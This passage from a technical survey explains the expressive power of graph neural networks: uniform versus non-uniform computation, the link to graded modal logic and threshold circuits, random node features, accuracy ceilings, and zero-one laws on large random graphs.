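Two papers from 2026 try to remove the limit on graph size. In *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs*, Amran, Gilat and Levie (2026) explain why this is hard. To make an infinite set of graphs compact, we need a distance that places graphs close together. But if it places them too close, network outputs jump between neighboring graphs, so the networks are no longer continuous. If the distance is too fine, networks give the same output to graphs that it treats as different.

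Earlier work either capped the graph size or divided each neighbor sum by the number of nodes $n$. Dividing by $n$ keeps the values bounded but only suits dense graphs, in which nodes connect to a sizable share of the others. In a cycle of 1,000 nodes, each node would receive 0.002 times the average of its neighbors' values, so the network could barely distinguish the cycle from a graph with no edges.

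Amran and colleagues treat a graph as an operator that takes a list of node values and returns the list of neighbor sums, with or without normalization. They add limit objects for growing sequences of graphs and prove that the resulting space is compact if the operators are uniformly bounded, meaning that no matrix row sums to more than a fixed $r$. For plain sums, this limits each node to at most $r$ neighbors but does not limit the number of nodes. Under this condition, message passing can approximate every continuous function on the space.

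The bound still excludes some graphs. The center of a star with 100 leaves has a row sum of 100. If we divide each entry by the square roots of the two nodes' degrees, a common normalization, the sum is still 10 and grows with the number of leaves. Dividing by $n$ instead keeps the sum below 1 but brings back the problem with sparse graphs.

The networks in this theorem also average over the nodes at the end instead of summing. A six-cycle and a twelve-cycle therefore get the same output, as do all graphs without edges if their nodes have equal features. The odd-or-even target from above takes different values on graphs at distance zero, so it is no longer continuous and doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem covers graphs of every size partly by excluding targets that depend on size.

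*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the link between separation and approximation doesn't show how to find the approximating function and only applies to graphs of a fixed size. The paper replaces this link with a result for Lipschitz networks, whose output changes by at most a constant times the distance between inputs. The result also assumes that, for any radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover the set of inputs. The training set consists of the centers of these balls. If a network fits the centers well and training also penalizes a large Lipschitz constant, the error is small everywhere, because every graph is close to a training graph and neither the network nor the target can change much between them.

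Graph neural networks that take a mean, a maximum or a normalized sum over neighbors can approximate some functions to within a small error. One example is PageRank, which scores a node by repeatedly averaging its neighbors' scores and multiplying the result by a damping factor. After $K$ rounds, the error is at most the damping factor raised to the power $K$. With a factor of 0.85, 29 layers bring the error below 0.01 on graphs of any size.

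Plain sums don't qualify if degrees are unbounded, as Wittig and colleagues show with complete graphs. Nodes in complete graphs of different sizes have degrees that differ by at least 1. If the degree is Lipschitz with constant $L$, these nodes are at least $1/L$ apart, so finitely many small balls can't cover them all. But plain sums let message passing match color refinement, so a guarantee for all graph sizes requires a weaker architecture or bounded degrees.

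A network can't learn a target that takes different values on inputs it can't separate. Wittig and colleagues tested this on shortest paths from a source node. Networks whose input marked the source had an error score of about 0.003 on graphs with 64 nodes and on graphs with 1,024. Without the mark, message passing scored between 0.84 and 0.99, because the input didn't show where the paths start. The theory doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches a low training loss, and the training set it requires may be hard to construct, though Wittig and colleagues found one with only $K+1$ graphs for shortest paths of up to $K$ steps.

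## Computing a function exactly on graphs of every size

Message passing can approximate PageRank on graphs of any size, but no fixed number of layers computes it exactly, because a node's score can depend on nodes arbitrarily far away. Logicians use a stricter standard, in which a formula either holds at a node or doesn't, and the same formula applies to every graph. For networks, Kostylev calls this uniform expressive power, meaning that a single network computes a function exactly on graphs of every size.

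Let $f$ be a function that gives a value to each node $v$ of each graph $G$, and let $|G|$ be the number of nodes. An architecture $\mathcal A$ can compute $f$ in two senses:

$$\text{uniformly:}\quad \exists N\in\mathcal A\ \ \forall (G,v):\ N(G,v)=f(G,v)$$

$$\text{non-uniformly:}\quad \forall n\ \ \exists N\in\mathcal A\ \ \forall (G,v)\text{ with }|G|\le n:\ N(G,v)=f(G,v)$$

The non-uniform version allows a new network, with more layers or different weights, whenever the limit on graph size goes up. To compare two architectures uniformly, we ask whether one can compute every function that the other can.

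### Reachability

Let $f$ be 1 at $v$ if some path leads to $v$ from a node with label 1, and 0 otherwise. A labeled node counts as reaching itself. Give each node its label as a single number, and let every layer compute

$$h_v^{(t)}=\sigma\Big(h_v^{(t-1)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(t-1)}\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\min(1,\max(0,x)).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the truncated ReLU, $\sigma(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. After $t$ layers, a node's value is 1 exactly if a labeled node lies within $t$ steps of it. On a path of four nodes with the label at the left end, the values go from 1, 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 0, 0, then to 1, 1, 1, 0 and then to 1, 1, 1, 1. A shortest path in a graph with $n$ nodes has at most $n-1$ edges, so $n-1$ layers give the right answer on every graph with at most $n$ nodes. Message passing therefore computes reachability non-uniformly.

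A message-passing network with a fixed number of layers can't compute, at every node of graphs of every size, whether any node in the graph has a given label. Suppose the network has $L$ layers, and take a path of $L+2$ nodes. The last node is $L+1$ steps from the first, so its label has no effect on the first node's output. But the correct output at the first node is 1 if only the last node has the label and 0 if no node has it. The network is therefore wrong in one of the two cases, whatever its width and weights.

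Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, use the same kind of path for a different property, "$v$ is red and some node in the graph is green". Message passing can't compute this property even non-uniformly. In a graph with two nodes and no edges, the red node never receives a message from the other node, so it can't determine the other's color however many layers the network has.

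Reachability can be computed with the same weights in every layer, but the number of layers has to grow with the graph. Kostylev notes that recurrent networks can therefore express it, since they repeat one layer as often as the graph requires. The limit on depth also explains his doubts about distinguishing power, because no single network of fixed depth gives the final colors of color refinement on every graph.

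Suppose AGGREGATE, COMBINE and the output function may be any functions. Then some network computes $f$ uniformly if and only if there is a fixed number $L$ such that $f$ takes the same value at any two nodes that have the same color after $L$ rounds of color refinement. Kostylev credits this result to Pflueger and colleagues. An $L$-layer network can't give such nodes different values. Conversely, an $L$-layer network with injective functions keeps all the information in the colors, and its output function can assign the value of $f$ to each color. That output function may be uncomputable, so for networks that someone could build, the theorem gives only an upper limit on what they can compute.

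### Graded modal logic

Barceló and colleagues studied yes-or-no functions on nodes that can be defined in first-order logic, whose formulas describe nodes and edges using "and", "not" and "there is a node such that". A single message-passing network can compute such a function if and only if the function can be defined in *graded modal logic*.

A formula of this logic is a node label, or is built from smaller formulas with "not", "and", and "at least $N$ neighbors of $x$ satisfy $\psi$", where $N$ is a fixed number. A quantifier can only range over the neighbors of the current node. An example is

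$$\varphi(x)=\mathrm{Red}(x)\wedge\exists^{\ge2}y\,\big(E(x,y)\wedge\neg\exists^{\ge1}x\,(E(y,x)\wedge\mathrm{Blue}(x))\big),$$

which holds at $x$ if $x$ is red and at least two of its neighbors have no blue neighbor.

To build a network for a formula, we list its subformulas, from the simplest to the whole formula, and give every node a vector with one entry per subformula. The entry should end up as 1 if the subformula holds at the node and 0 if it doesn't. The entries for colors start with their correct values, and all others start at 0. For $\varphi$ there are six entries. Suppose a red node $a$ has three green neighbors $b$, $c$ and $d$, and a blue node $e$ is connected only to $d$. The right-hand side of each rule uses values from the previous layer.

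| Entry | Subformula | Rule | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | $\sigma(h_{v,1})$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Blue | $\sigma(h_{v,2})$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Has a blue neighbor | $\sigma(\sum_u h_{u,2})$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Has no blue neighbor | $\sigma(1-h_{v,3})$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | At least two neighbors satisfy entry 4 | $\sigma(\sum_u h_{u,4}-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
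| 6 | $\varphi$ | $\sigma(h_{v,1}+h_{v,5}-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every layer applies all six rules with the same weights. Entry $k$ depends only on earlier entries, so it is right from layer $k$ on, but it may be wrong before that. For example, if we delete $c$, the formula no longer holds at $a$, but entry 6 at $a$ is 1 after the third layer and returns to 0 in the fourth. After six layers the answer is right on every graph. The size of the graph doesn't matter because $\sigma$ caps large sums at 1. If $a$ had a million neighbors that had no blue neighbor, the sum in entry 5 would be 999,999, but the entry would still be 1.

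The other half of the theorem relies on a result by Otto. If a first-order formula isn't equivalent to any formula of graded modal logic, then there are two nodes in finite graphs that get the same color in every round of refinement, even though the formula holds at only one of them. Every message-passing network gives the same output for both nodes, so none computes the formula. An example is the formula for "$x$ lies on a triangle", which holds at every node of the two triangles and at no node of the six-cycle.

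Color refinement and the two-variable logic $C_2$ separate the same graphs, so we might expect networks to compute every $C_2$ formula, but they don't. "$x$ is red and some node is blue" takes two variables, and message passing fails on it for the same reason as before. Barceló and colleagues prove that a global readout in each layer is enough to compute every $C_2$ formula. (The converse fails, since networks with a global readout also recognize the linear orders described earlier, which no $C_2$ formula defines.)

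They also trained networks on this formula, using 5,000 graphs with 50 to 100 nodes each. A single layer with a global readout labeled every node correctly, even in larger test graphs. On line-shaped graphs, seven layers without a readout labeled about 89 percent of nodes correctly, compared with about 80 percent for answering "no" everywhere. On a harder formula, which nests three counts of non-neighbors, the best network with readouts labeled only 82 percent of the training nodes correctly. The theorem guarantees that some network of this kind labels all of them correctly, but training did not find one.

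### Counts without a fixed limit

A network can compare two counts, whereas graded modal logic can only compare a count with a fixed number. For example, the rule $\sigma(\sum_u\mathrm{red}_u-\sum_u\mathrm{blue}_u)$ gives 1 exactly if a node has more red neighbors than blue ones. No formula of graded modal logic defines this property, because if $p$ is larger than every number in the formula, the formula has the same truth value at a node with $p+1$ red and $p$ blue neighbors as at a node with $p$ red and $p+1$ blue ones. The property isn't definable in first-order logic either, so this example doesn't contradict the theorem.

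*The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2023) gives an upper limit using a logic called GFO+C. Formulas in this logic also quantify only over neighbors, but they have variables for whole numbers. They can add, multiply and compare numbers, and count the neighbors that satisfy a condition. Every yes-or-no function on nodes that a single network computes is definable in GFO+C if the network's weights are rational and its activation function is piecewise linear, like ReLU.

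The logic can define more than these networks can compute. For example, GFO+C can easily express "the number of neighbors is odd" as "there is a number $y$ such that $2y+1$ equals the number of neighbors." No ReLU network with sums computes this property, for much the same reason that none matches the odd-or-even target from the last section. On a star with $n$ leaves, the entries at the center are polynomials in $n$ once $n$ is large enough, so a threshold on them gives the same answer for all large $n$.

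Graded modal logic would need an infinitely long formula to express that a node has an odd number of neighbors (exactly one, or exactly three, or exactly five, and so on). Hauke and Wałęga prove in *How Aggregation Functions Affect the Uniform Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* that networks with unrestricted functions compute exactly the properties defined by such infinite formulas whose quantifiers are nested to a finite depth.

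Kostylev shows that a weaker class of networks computes exactly the finite formulas built from labels with "and", "or" and "some neighbor satisfies". These networks take the maximum over the neighbors, have no negative weights, and use an activation function that is increasing, unbounded and never negative, so extra edges or labels can never turn a "yes" into a "no". To check whether a formula without "or" guarantees a "yes", we can draw it as a tree and run the network on the tree. If the root gets a "yes", so does every node that satisfies the formula. Up to equivalence, only finitely many such trees are no deeper than the network's number of layers, and the network's function is the "or" of the formulas whose trees get a "yes" at the root.

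### Threshold circuits

GFO+C also connects graph neural networks with circuit complexity. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of threshold, "and", "or" and "not" gates can solve. The number of gates in these circuits may grow at most polynomially with the input length. Every property definable in GFO+C is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

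Grohe then allows a separate network for each graph size $n$, provided that the depth stays bounded and the *weight*, which is the number of units plus the sum of the absolute values of all parameters, is at most polynomial in $n$. Such families compute exactly the properties that GFO+C defines when its formulas may also look up arbitrary fixed tables of numbers. This holds for irrational parameters and for sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU. The properties are all still in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, in the version that allows an unrelated circuit for each input length. The result does not cover the reachability network above, since its depth is $n-1$.

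These families compute everything in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if they have a global readout, each node starts with a random number, and the answer only has to be right with probability at least 3/4. The random numbers very probably all differ, so they order the nodes, and counting logic is known to match $\mathsf{TC}^0$ on ordered graphs. Grohe leaves open what such families compute with random numbers but no global readout.

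*On the Computational Capability of Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for networks with a constant number of layers, vectors whose length grows at most in proportion to $n$, and numbers with polynomially many bits. These networks cannot decide whether a graph is connected unless $\mathsf{TC}^0$ equals $\mathsf{NC}^1$, a class of circuits whose depth may grow like $\log n$. Ordinary message passing on graphs whose nodes all have the same features cannot decide connectivity at any depth, even without that condition, because it cannot distinguish a six-cycle from two triangles. The bound is informative for networks that can tell the nodes apart and combine information from the whole graph in one step.

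### Is uniformity too strict?

The network for $\varphi$ depends on the truncated ReLU, which is exactly 0 or exactly 1 outside a short interval. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto (2024) show in *Is Uniform Expressivity Too Restrictive?* that sigmoid and tanh cannot replace it, even if the output only has to be at least $1-\varepsilon$ for "yes" and at most $\varepsilon$ for "no", for some $\varepsilon$ below one half. No sigmoid or tanh network meets this requirement on all graphs for the graded modal logic formula that holds at a node if each of its neighbors has at least two neighbors.

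The proof compares two trees. In both, the root has $m$ children, and all but one of these have $k$ children of their own. The exceptional child has no children in the first tree and one child in the second, so the formula fails at the first root and holds at the second. With the truncated ReLU, a node with $d$ neighbors can send $\sigma(2-d)$, which is 1 for the exceptional child in the first tree and exactly 0 for all the others. Sigmoids can't do this, because a nonconstant combination of sigmoids equals 0 for only finitely many values of $d$. If $k$ is large, each ordinary child therefore sends a small nonzero number.

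Suppose the error per child is 0.001 and there are 10,000 children. The root receives about 11 in the first tree and about 10 in the second, which the sigmoid turns into 0.99998 and 0.99995. Better weights reduce the error per child, but for any fixed weights, the two outputs are again nearly equal when $m$ is large enough.

The problem disappears if the network may grow slightly with the largest number of neighbors, $\Delta$. Some small combinations of sigmoids map 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 and are flat at both points. Each application then roughly squares a small error, so 0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001, then 0.00000001, which is small enough that the total error over a million neighbors stays small. The number of applications needed grows like $\log\log\Delta$. For the formula above, Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto prove a bound of about 93 units per layer's network for $\Delta=1{,}000$ and about 107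 for $\Delta=1{,}000{,}000$.

In an experiment with hand-set weights and a related activation function based on arctan, eight or fewer repetitions failed to separate the two trees once they had more than about 1,500 nodes, while ten repetitions worked up to 4,000. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto also trained sigmoid and truncated-ReLU networks on this formula and a second one. The errors were similar, though slightly lower for the sigmoid. But the training graphs had an average degree of 5, so they probably lacked the huge neighborhoods on which the sigmoid fails. The paper concludes that uniform expressive power is desirable but should be used alongside other measures.

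Luo and Virtema (2026) extend the uniform notion to other architectures in *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks*. In their *template* networks, a node collects information from every way of fitting a small pattern into the graph around it. If the pattern is an edge, this is ordinary message passing. If it is a triangle, a node in the two triangles receives messages and a node in the six-cycle receives none. Each set of patterns has its own version of color refinement and its own graded modal logic, with quantifiers such as "at least $N$ placements of the pattern satisfy $\psi$". The logic has exactly the same expressive power as the networks if the networks cap their counts, treating any number of equal messages above some constant as that constant.

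This result doesn't resolve the 2024 objection, because a capped count has to stay exactly constant beyond the cap, and a fixed sigmoid network with sums can't do that.

No single ReLU network computes reachability, and no single sigmoid network computes the tree formula. Uniform expressive power doesn't distinguish these two cases, but they are very different in practice. The ReLU network fails on a path two nodes longer than its number of layers, and fixing this takes depth proportional to $n$. The sigmoid network fails only at nodes with very many neighbors, and a few more units fix it. But non-uniform expressive power is too permissive if we don't limit the network's size. On graphs with labels from a finite list, the lookup table from the last section computes every function that respects color refinement, so the informative result is how fast the network has to grow with $n$.

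### The order of the choices

*Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs* (2026) objects to comparisons based on isomorphism tests because they allow a different network for each pair of graphs, so they don't describe what one fixed network does on all the data. The notions so far differ mainly in when we choose the network. In the table, $f$ is the target function, $x$ and $y$ are inputs (graphs, or nodes in graphs), $|x|$ is the number of nodes, and $N$ is an instance of the architecture.

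| Notion | Order of "for all" and "there exists" |
|---|---|
| Uniform computation | $\exists N\ \forall x:\ N(x)=f(x)$ |
| Non-uniform computation | $\forall n\ \exists N\ \forall x,\ \lvert x\rvert\le n:\ N(x)=f(x)$ |
| Approximation | $\forall n\ \forall\varepsilon>0\ \exists N\ \forall x,\ \lvert x\rvert\le n:\ \lVert N(x)-f(x)\rVert<\varepsilon$ |
| Joint separation | $\forall n\ \exists N\ \forall x,y,\ \lvert x\rvert,\lvert y\rvert\le n,\ f(x)\ne f(y):\ N(x)\ne N(y)$ |
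| Pairwise separation | $\forall x,y,\ f(x)\ne f(y)\ \exists N:\ N(x)\ne N(y)$ |

Computing a function non-uniformly does not imply computing it uniformly, as reachability shows. Approximation does not imply exact computation. For a single node with a feature $x$ between 0 and 1, ReLU networks approximate $x^2$ as closely as we like but never compute it exactly, because their outputs are piecewise linear. Separation does not imply approximation either. The target from the last section checks whether two connected nodes have equal features $x_1$ and $x_2$. A network that computes $|x_1-x_2|$ separates all inputs with different targets, but no continuous network approximates the target.

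If labels come from a finite list, and we may join the outputs of instances and apply a feed-forward network to the result, the last four notions are equivalent and only uniform computation is stronger.

| Implication | When it holds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform → non-uniform | Always | The same network works for every $n$. |
| Non-uniform → approximation | Always | An error of zero is below every $\varepsilon$. |
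| Non-uniform → joint separation | Always | Exact outputs differ wherever $f$ does. |
| Approximation → pairwise separation | Always | An error below half the distance between $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ keeps the outputs apart. |
| Joint → pairwise separation | Always | Choose $n$ at least as large as both inputs. |
| Pairwise → joint separation | Finite list of labels, outputs joined | Networks for all the pairs run side by side. |
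| Pairwise separation → approximation | Continuous $f$, compact set of inputs, outputs joined, final feed-forward network | This is the separation-to-approximation theorem. |
| Pairwise separation → non-uniform | Finite list of labels, outputs joined, final feed-forward network | A lookup table stores the value of $f$ for each output. |

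## Sample space and data distribution

In both tables, $x$ ranges over all graphs, or over all graphs with at most $n$ nodes. Few tasks involve all of these graphs. A network that predicts properties of molecules without rings only receives trees, so its output on a six-cycle doesn't matter. Those trees make up its sample space, and the data distribution gives their probabilities.

A smaller sample space never makes a task harder, because a network that is right on every graph in a set is also right on every subset. But it can change how two architectures compare. Over the set of all graphs, the degree architecture and the triangle architecture from earlier are incomparable. On trees, the degree architecture is strictly more powerful, because no tree contains a triangle. On twelve-node graphs in which every node has two neighbors, the triangle architecture is strictly more powerful, because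 these graphs all have the same degree list.

### Trees of bounded diameter

On trees of diameter at most some fixed $d$, message passing computes every function of the nodes, as Kostylev points out. If AGGREGATE and COMBINE are injective, then after $d$ layers a node's vector encodes its own features, those of its neighbors, those of their neighbors, and so on for $d$ steps. This record contains repetitions because messages also travel back the way they came, but in a tree we can delete them. Each neighbor's list has exactly one entry for the node we came from, and we can work out what that entry looks like, so we delete one copy of it. This leaves the tree rooted at the node, and the output function can look up the right value for it.

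For example, the record at the end node of a three-node path shows one neighbor, which has two neighbors. Removing the end node from the neighbor's list leaves one further node. If the diameter is at most two, no node can lie beyond it, so the record fits only a three-node path. This argument fails for graphs with cycles. The record at a node of a triangle looks like the one from the middle of a long path, because it doesn't show when two entries stand for the same node.

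A bound on the diameter does not bound the number of nodes. A star has diameter two however many leaves it has, so a single network covers all stars. Kostylev's result allows any output function, including one that checks whether the number of leaves is odd. ReLU networks with sums can't check this, as we saw, even if the inputs are only trees.

### Unique node labels

Many molecules have rings. The ten carbon atoms of decalin form two six-atom rings that share a bond, and the ten of bicyclopentyl form two five-atom rings joined by a bond. Both graphs are connected, and color refinement can't tell them apart. It sorts the atoms of each into the same three groups: two atoms with three neighbors, four atoms next to those, and four atoms further away.

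The problem disappears if every node has a unique label. Loukas proved that message passing can then compute every computable function of a connected graph if the layer functions can carry out any computation, the depth is at least the graph's diameter, and the width is unlimited. The proof matches message passing with a standard model of distributed computing, in which machines on a network exchange messages in rounds.

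The idea is that each node collects a list of edges. Number the nodes of a six-cycle from 1 to 6 and suppose that each node starts with its own edges. Node 1 starts with 1–2 and 1–6. After one layer it also has 2–3 and 5–6, and after two layers it has all six. In two triangles, node 1 has 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 after one layer, and no later layer adds anything. It never receives any message from the other triangle, which is why the theorem requires connected graphs. (If the nodes don't start with their own edges, they may need one more layer than the diameter.)

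This is consistent with the limit set by color refinement, because labels count as features. If all ten atoms start with different colors, one round of refinement separates decalin from bicyclopentyl. The sample space has changed and now consists of labeled graphs.

But the labels also bring back the problem that message passing was meant to solve. The atoms of decalin can be numbered in 907,200 different ways, and the network's construction doesn't guarantee the same output for all of them. Loukas tested this by training networks to detect whether a graph contains a cycle of four nodes. With no labels, or with node degrees as features, the network couldn't detect the cycles even in its training data. With labels that stayed the same from graph to graph, it solved the task exactly. With unique labels that changed from graph to graph, it failed to generalize to new graphs. With consistent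 labels, small networks classified every test graph correctly if the graphs had at most 16 nodes, but on the largest graphs, with about 40 nodes, the best network stayed below 80 percent accuracy.

### Answers that must not depend on the labels

Usually we want to use the labels without letting the choice of labels affect the answer. In *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) give each node a different real number as its label and require the answer to be the same for every choice of labels. They ask which yes-or-no properties of nodes a single network can compute under this requirement on graphs of every size.

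Unique labels can make even simple networks more expressive. A network that takes the maximum over neighbors can't count them, because two equal messages have the same maximum as one. With unique labels, a node can subtract the smallest label among its neighbors from the largest. The difference is positive exactly when the node has at least two neighbors, whatever the labels are.

Networks with sums and arbitrary COMBINE functions can compute every property that depends only on the part of the graph within a fixed number of steps. If COMBINE has to be continuous, whether this still holds depends on how we read the output. For example, in a graph where every node has two neighbors, we can test whether a node lies outside every triangle by comparing its neighbors' labels with the labels of those neighbors' other neighbors. The two pairs of nodes are the same in a triangle and different in any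 longer cycle. A two-layer network can compute the difference between the sums of the two pairs of labels and the difference between the sums of their squares, then add the absolute values. In a triangle the output is always 0. For node 1 in a six-cycle numbered in order, the pairs are 2 and 6, and 3 and 5. Their sums are both 8, but the sums of squares are 40 and 34, so the output is 6.

So if a positive output means "yes" and 0 means "no", this network is right for all labels. But the margin can be tiny: if the labels around the six-cycle are 1, 2, 3, 1.001, 2.001 and 3.001, the output at the first node is only 0.002. As the last three labels approach the first three, a six-cycle becomes indistinguishable from a triangle traversed twice, and the output of any continuous network approaches its output on the triangle. A continuous network therefore can't give the two cycles different answers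 if its output must be positive for one answer and negative for the other, and never 0. Soeteman and colleagues prove more generally that continuous networks gain nothing from unique labels under this stricter rule. They leave open whether labels help ordinary ReLU networks with sums under the more lenient rule.

### Random labels

If a dataset has no unique labels, we can generate them at random. Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization*, show that this makes message passing with a global readout universal on graphs of bounded size. For every invariant function $f$, every size limit $n$, and all $\varepsilon,\delta>0$, there is a network whose random output $X(G)$ satisfies

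$$\Pr\big(|f(G)-X(G)|\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta\quad\text{for every graph } G \text{ with at most } n \text{ nodes}.$$

The proof builds on the logical results from the previous section. If all nodes have different labels, a $C_2$ sentence can describe the graph completely by listing which labels share an edge. A finite "or" of such sentences describes any set of labeled graphs of bounded size, and a network with a global readout can compute that "or". The remaining step is to show that random labels rarely coincide. If $n$ nodes draw from $k$ equally likely values, the probability that at least two agree is at most $n(n-1)/(2k)$. With 100 nodes and a million values, this bound is about 0.5 percent.

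As with other universality theorems, the network may be enormous. Its output also varies between runs on the same graph, and only the distribution of outputs is the same for isomorphic graphs. Soeteman and ten Cate (2025), in *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization*, get a deterministic result that does not depend on the numbering by marking one node, running a network, and repeating this for every node. We can nest the procedure to mark up to $d$ nodes at once. With $d\ge n$, it can distinguish any two nodes in $n$-node graphs unless an isomorphism maps one to the other. Marking up to $d$ nodes takes about $n^{d+2}$ messages per layer, or 100 million for 100 nodes and $d=2$.

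The theorem of Abboud and colleagues allows a different network for each graph size $n$. Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, study a single network that must handle all sizes. They average its output over the random labels and require a Lipschitz constant $L$ that is the same for every graph, so moving every label by at most $\delta$ changes the output by at most $L\delta$. Networks that take a mean or maximum over neighbors and average over the nodes at the end have such a constant, as do networks with plain sums if the degrees are bounded.

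Under this condition, a finite number of labels works almost as well as a continuous range. If the labels are random numbers between 0 and 1 and we round each one to the nearest of $m$ evenly spaced values, the average output changes by at most $L/(2m)$. With $L=10$, 100 values keep the change to at most 0.05, even on a graph with a million nodes, where about 10,000 nodes share each label.

Nerem and colleagues use this to construct a function that no such network approximates on all graphs. Each graph in the construction contains many copies of two triangles and a six-cycle, joined by gadgets like those of Cai, Fürer and Immerman. Message passing can't separate the two graphs if, in any one copy, the triangles' six nodes all get the same color and the cycle's six nodes also all share a color. With $q$ colors, the probability of this in a given copy is $q^{-10}$, which is 1/1024 for two colors.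 Only about one random coloring in 17,500 avoids it in every copy when there are 10,000 copies, and only about one in 300 million when there are 20,000, so adding colors helps far more than adding runs.

Random colors and the Weisfeiler-Leman tests are incomparable. For every $k$, a network with two random colors and a single run separates, with good probability, some pair that $k$-WL doesn't. But for any fixed number of colors and runs, 3-WL (which the paper calls 2-WL) separates a pair that the random colors don't.

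### The lowest possible accuracy

In the least favorable sample space, $k$-WL can't separate any of the $m$ non-isomorphic graphs, and each graph has a different label. An architecture no more powerful than $k$-WL must then give the same answer for all $m$ graphs, so it can be correct for at most one of them. If the graphs are equally common, its highest possible accuracy is $1/m$. Subramonian and colleagues describe such a task but incorrectly conclude that the architecture must score 0 percent.

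For example, there are nine graphs with twelve nodes in which every node has two neighbors. They correspond to the ways to split twelve nodes into cycles of length three or more, from a single twelve-cycle to four triangles. Color refinement can't distinguish any two of them, so if they are equally likely and each has a different label, message passing can reach an accuracy of at most 1/9. Larger numbers of nodes allow more such graphs, so the maximum accuracy can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

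Subramonian and colleagues also consider a sample space that consists of all the graphs that $k$-WL fails to distinguish, and again conclude that the score must be 0 percent. Here the ceiling depends on the labels. If all the graphs have the same label, a constant answer is always right. In general, let $C$ run over the groups of graphs that an architecture can't separate from one another, and let $Q(C,y)$ be the probability of a graph from group $C$ with label $y$. Then

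$$\text{accuracy}\ \le\ \sum_C \max_y Q(C,y),$$

because the best a network can do is to give each group its most common label. If the twelve-cycle makes up 60 percent of the test graphs in the example above, the ceiling is at least 60 percent, not 11. (On standard benchmarks it is usually close to 100 percent, since color refinement separates nearly all of their graphs.)

Abboud and colleagues built a dataset of 600 pairs of graphs on which ordinary message passing can score at most 50 percent. Each graph encodes a logical formula. In every pair, one formula is satisfiable and the other isn't, but color refinement can't separate the graphs. With random labels, the same kind of network scored between 96.6 and 98.0 percent, depending on the distribution of the labels, though it learned more slowly and needed careful tuning. An architecture with the power of 3-WL, which can separate the pairs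 in theory, scored 50 percent. So the proof that expressive power limits ordinary message passing here comes from the theorem about color refinement, not from a score of 50 percent.

### Large random graphs

The graphs in these examples are unusual. If a separate fair coin toss decides whether each pair of $n$ nodes shares an edge, all graphs on these nodes are equally likely. Babai, Erdős and Selkow proved in 1980 that the probability that color refinement identifies the resulting graph, meaning that it separates the graph from every non-isomorphic graph, tends to 1 as $n$ grows.

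The proof uses the $3\log_2 n$ nodes with the highest degrees. In a large enough random graph, these degrees are very probably all different, so the first round of refinement gives each of these nodes its own color. The second round separates any two nodes that have different neighbors among them. There are $2^{3\log_2 n}=n^3$ possible patterns of such neighbors and only about $n^2/2$ pairs of nodes, so two nodes rarely have the same pattern. Once every node has its own color, one more round records all the edges. Color refinement uses the degrees of all nodes, so it works on much smaller graphs than the proof requires. In a graph with 100 nodes, two nodes of equal degree still share a color after the second round only if their lists of about 50 neighbor degrees also match.

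This seems to suggest that message passing is nearly perfect on random graphs. But Adam-Day, Iliant and Ceylan (2023), in *Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks*, found that many fixed yes-or-no classifiers give almost all large random graphs the same answer. Their main theorem covers Graph Convolutional Networks on random graphs in which every pair of nodes shares an edge with the same probability $r$, and node features are independent draws from one distribution. As $n$ grows, the probability of a "yes" tends either to 0 or to 1 if four conditions hold:

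1. The feature distribution has thin tails, as bounded and normally distributed features do.
2. The activation function is Lipschitz, like ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.
3. The readout averages the node vectors.
4. The vector to which the average converges does not lie exactly on the boundary between "yes" and "no".

The theorem follows from the law of large numbers. Suppose every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and half of all pairs of nodes share an edge. In a graph with 10,000 nodes, a node has about 5,000 neighbors, and the mean of their features is 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.007. All nodes therefore have nearly the same value after one layer. Each later layer averages nearly equal values, so it also brings every node close to a single vector that depends only on the weights and the mean feature.

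Suppose a one-layer network multiplies the mean over each node and its neighbors by 2, subtracts 0.3, applies ReLU, averages over all nodes, and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.6. The result is close to 0.7. With 100 nodes its standard deviation is about 0.1, so the network answers "yes" for about 84 percent of graphs. With 10,000 nodes the standard deviation is about 0.01, and the network almost never answers "no". If we set the threshold at 0.7 instead, "yes" and "no" are about equally common at every size. The fourth condition rules out this case.

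The law holds for any weights, trained or untrained. In experiments, Adam-Day and colleagues observed it even on fairly small graphs and with a single layer. They also proved a version for networks with sums under different conditions, including that the activation function is constant for very large and very negative inputs. In 2024, Adam-Day, Benedikt, Ceylan and Finkelshtein extended the approach to numerical outputs, which converge to a constant, and to more kinds of random graphs, including sparse ones.

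Both theorems can hold because two graphs can have different values and still get the same classification. The network above might give two large random graphs the values 0.7012 and 0.6995. They count as separated because the values differ, but the classifier answers "yes" for both. Color refinement preserves differences of any size, whereas a fixed classifier gives the same answer when the difference is smaller than the distance from either value to its threshold.

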